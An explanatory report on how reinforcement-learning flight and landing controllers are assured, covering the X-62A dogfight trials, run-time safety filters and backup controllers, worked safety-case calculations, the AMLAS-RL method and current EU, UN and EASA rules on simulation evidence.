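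### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to imitate other aircraft and test new flight software. In December 2022, learned controllers flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Engineers had trained the controllers in simulation. Shield AI, one of the suppliers, describes "extensive reinforcement learning (RL) training" in *Autonomy for the World*. In September 2023, the controllers began mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots.

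In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the manager of the military research programme behind the dogfights reported no major problems on the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA didn't say what the differences were. Aerospace America reported that DARPA and the Air Force also kept secret how often the AI won.

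Two safeguards didn't depend on the learned software. Pilots on board could disconnect it at any time, and an automatic system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, the Air Force had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it installed the AI. Simulation had a supporting role. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a related flight test, calls the safety pilot the "last line of safety" and requires the team to simulate every scenario before flying it.

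*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. But over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, often overnight, and switched between several suppliers' controllers. The flights therefore can't establish a tight upper bound on any one version's failure rate.

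*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A trials had not covered. Later campaigns have filled part of this gap. In one, an AI controller used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. In another, at least five controllers tried to dodge simulated missiles, and the crew took over when a trial ended or the controller exceeded its safety limits, according to Aerospace America.

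### How a backup controller takes over in time

Switching off the controller is safe for InnoCube, but a spacecraft about to land would crash. It needs a backup controller, and the monitor has to hand over control while a safe landing is still possible.

Suppose the spacecraft is falling straight down at speed v. At full power, its main engine produces an upward acceleration u, and gravity pulls it down with acceleration g. The distance it needs to stop is:

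stopping distance = v² / (2 × (u − g))

If a spacecraft is descending at 6 metres per second (v), its engine provides an upward acceleration of 4 metres per second squared (u) and gravity is 2 metres per second squared (g), it needs 9 metres to stop. A monitor that hands over to the backup controller at 10 metres leaves a margin of one metre. But if the real engine is 10% weaker than the engineers think, u is 3.6 and the stopping distance is 11.25 metres, so the backup controller takes over too late. The safeguard therefore needs an accurate model as well, although a much simpler one than the full simulator.

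More general safety filters work on the same principle. At each moment, the software calculates the path the vehicle would follow if the backup controller took over. The learned controller stays in control as long as that path avoids danger and ends in a safe state. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied such a filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a detailed simulation of the X-62A.

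A safety filter has since flown on the real aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human, not a learned policy, was flying, but the tests are still good evidence about the filter because it has to block dangerous commands whatever their source.

A filter can also hide faults in a policy. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a filter that kept a neural-network controller safe even though the controller had been trained without regard to safety. A developer who counted only collisions would think this controller was safe by itself, so the test log should also record every intervention by the filter.

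### An assurance case for the spacecraft

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use and environment. The developer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each.

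For the spacecraft, the main claim might be: "When the spacecraft lands at the test site in winds of up to 10 metres per second, it crashes less than 1% of the time." Here is a short case for it, with invented evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The simulated landings cover the conditions at the site, and the oracle recognises every kind of crash. | Wind records, a survey of the ground and a hazard analysis |
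| In the simulator, the policy crashes in less than 0.1% of landings. | 3,000 new random landings without a crash, run by a separate team |
| **Simulator validity:** the real crash rate is at most 0.9 percentage points higher than the simulated one. | Measurements of the engines and sensors, real flights replayed in the simulator, and paired real and simulated landings |
| The policy that flies is the one that the team tested. | Software records, and a rule that the tests start again after any retraining |

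The two percentages add up to the 1% in the main claim. Without the claim about simulator validity, the 3,000 landings would be evidence only about a simulated spacecraft.

That claim is also the hardest to support. With paired landings alone, the team would need about 330 crash-free pairs, more than the 299 real landings needed to support the main claim without a simulator.

To use fewer real landings, the team has to base its argument on evidence about individual components. It can measure the engine's thrust and the sensors' noise, then repeat the simulated landings across the full range of plausible values. This costs much less, but it covers only the errors that someone anticipated. The InnoCube simulator also used data from the satellite's components but still lacked the wheels' 20-second delay.

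A backup controller offers another way to support the main claim:

P(crash) = P(policy gets into danger) × P(backup fails once the policy is in danger)

If the spacecraft needs its backup in fewer than 10% of landings, and the backup fails in fewer than 10% of those, the spacecraft crashes in less than 1% of landings. The team could test this with 36 real landings and 36 staged emergencies. If the backup is never needed in the landings and always recovers in the emergencies, the 72 tests together would support the 1% claim with 95% confidence. The team could stage the emergencies safely at high altitude by having the software treat a chosen altitude as the ground.

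The calculation works only if the staged emergencies resemble the ones the policy will cause. A weak engine, for example, could get the policy into danger and also stop the backup from rescuing it, so the backup would fail more often in use than in the tests. The search methods that find failures in simulation give the team realistic emergencies to stage.

### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

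AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If the component fails at one stage, the developers return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

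AMLAS assumes that developers collect a dataset and train on it. In reinforcement learning, the simulator usually generates the data during training. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore turned the requirements for data into requirements for the simulator and the training:

- Accuracy: the simulator must reproduce the real dynamics.
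- Completeness: it must cover the environment in which the system will operate.
- Relevance: the policy's simulated inputs must match those it will receive from the real sensors.
- Balance: training must explore widely and return to situations where the policy needs more practice.

In AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, the data stage produces plans, rather than datasets, for training, internal tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work.

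The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
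| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met every requirement in the random trials but missed two when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. The example shows why verifiers need difficult tests as well as random ones.

It also contains mistakes that a reviewer of a real safety case should catch. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% can't rule out a true rate of about 57%, which is below the required 60%. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the results are averages, and an average of 15.5 steps could include many missions that exceeded it. The verifiers also used a model checker, and the printed formulas swap the codes for the goal and the obstacle. Read literally, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest the actual check used the right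 codes.

Above all, the example assumes that the simulator is valid. Imrie and colleagues say that the software can capture the vehicle and its environment "perfectly", which is easy because the vehicle exists only in a simulator. The model checker doesn't provide an independent check, because its probabilities come from 5,000 runs in the same simulator. They plan a version with a physical robot, which would have to address whether the simulator is valid.

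### What regulators require

Under EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that its tools are credible in five respects: what they can do, how closely they reproduce real data, whether their code and data are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle's intended operating conditions. This assessment should reveal faults in the code like the spacecraft simulator's thruster bug.

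On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must produce a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use. Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

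Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month. The treaty governing these regulations normally gives countries six months to object, so early 2027 is more likely.

A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant for a wider group of countries, including the United States, which would have to put it into national law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft relies on the manufacturer's safety argument instead of explicit performance figures. A manufacturer would therefore have to choose and defend its own limits on failure rates.

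The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them for public comment. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

| Document | Status | Simulators or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
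| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Requires a credibility assessment of simulation tools |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026, probably not yet in force | Requires credible virtual testing and a safety case |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Draft, due for a vote in June 2026 | Combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case |
| UN guidance on both UN regulations | Draft | Explains how to assess a simulator's credibility, without new obligations |
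| EASA proposal 2025-07 | Draft | Leaves reinforcement learning for later |

A company seeking approval for a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning has no detailed EASA specification to follow yet, even if its simulation results are excellent.
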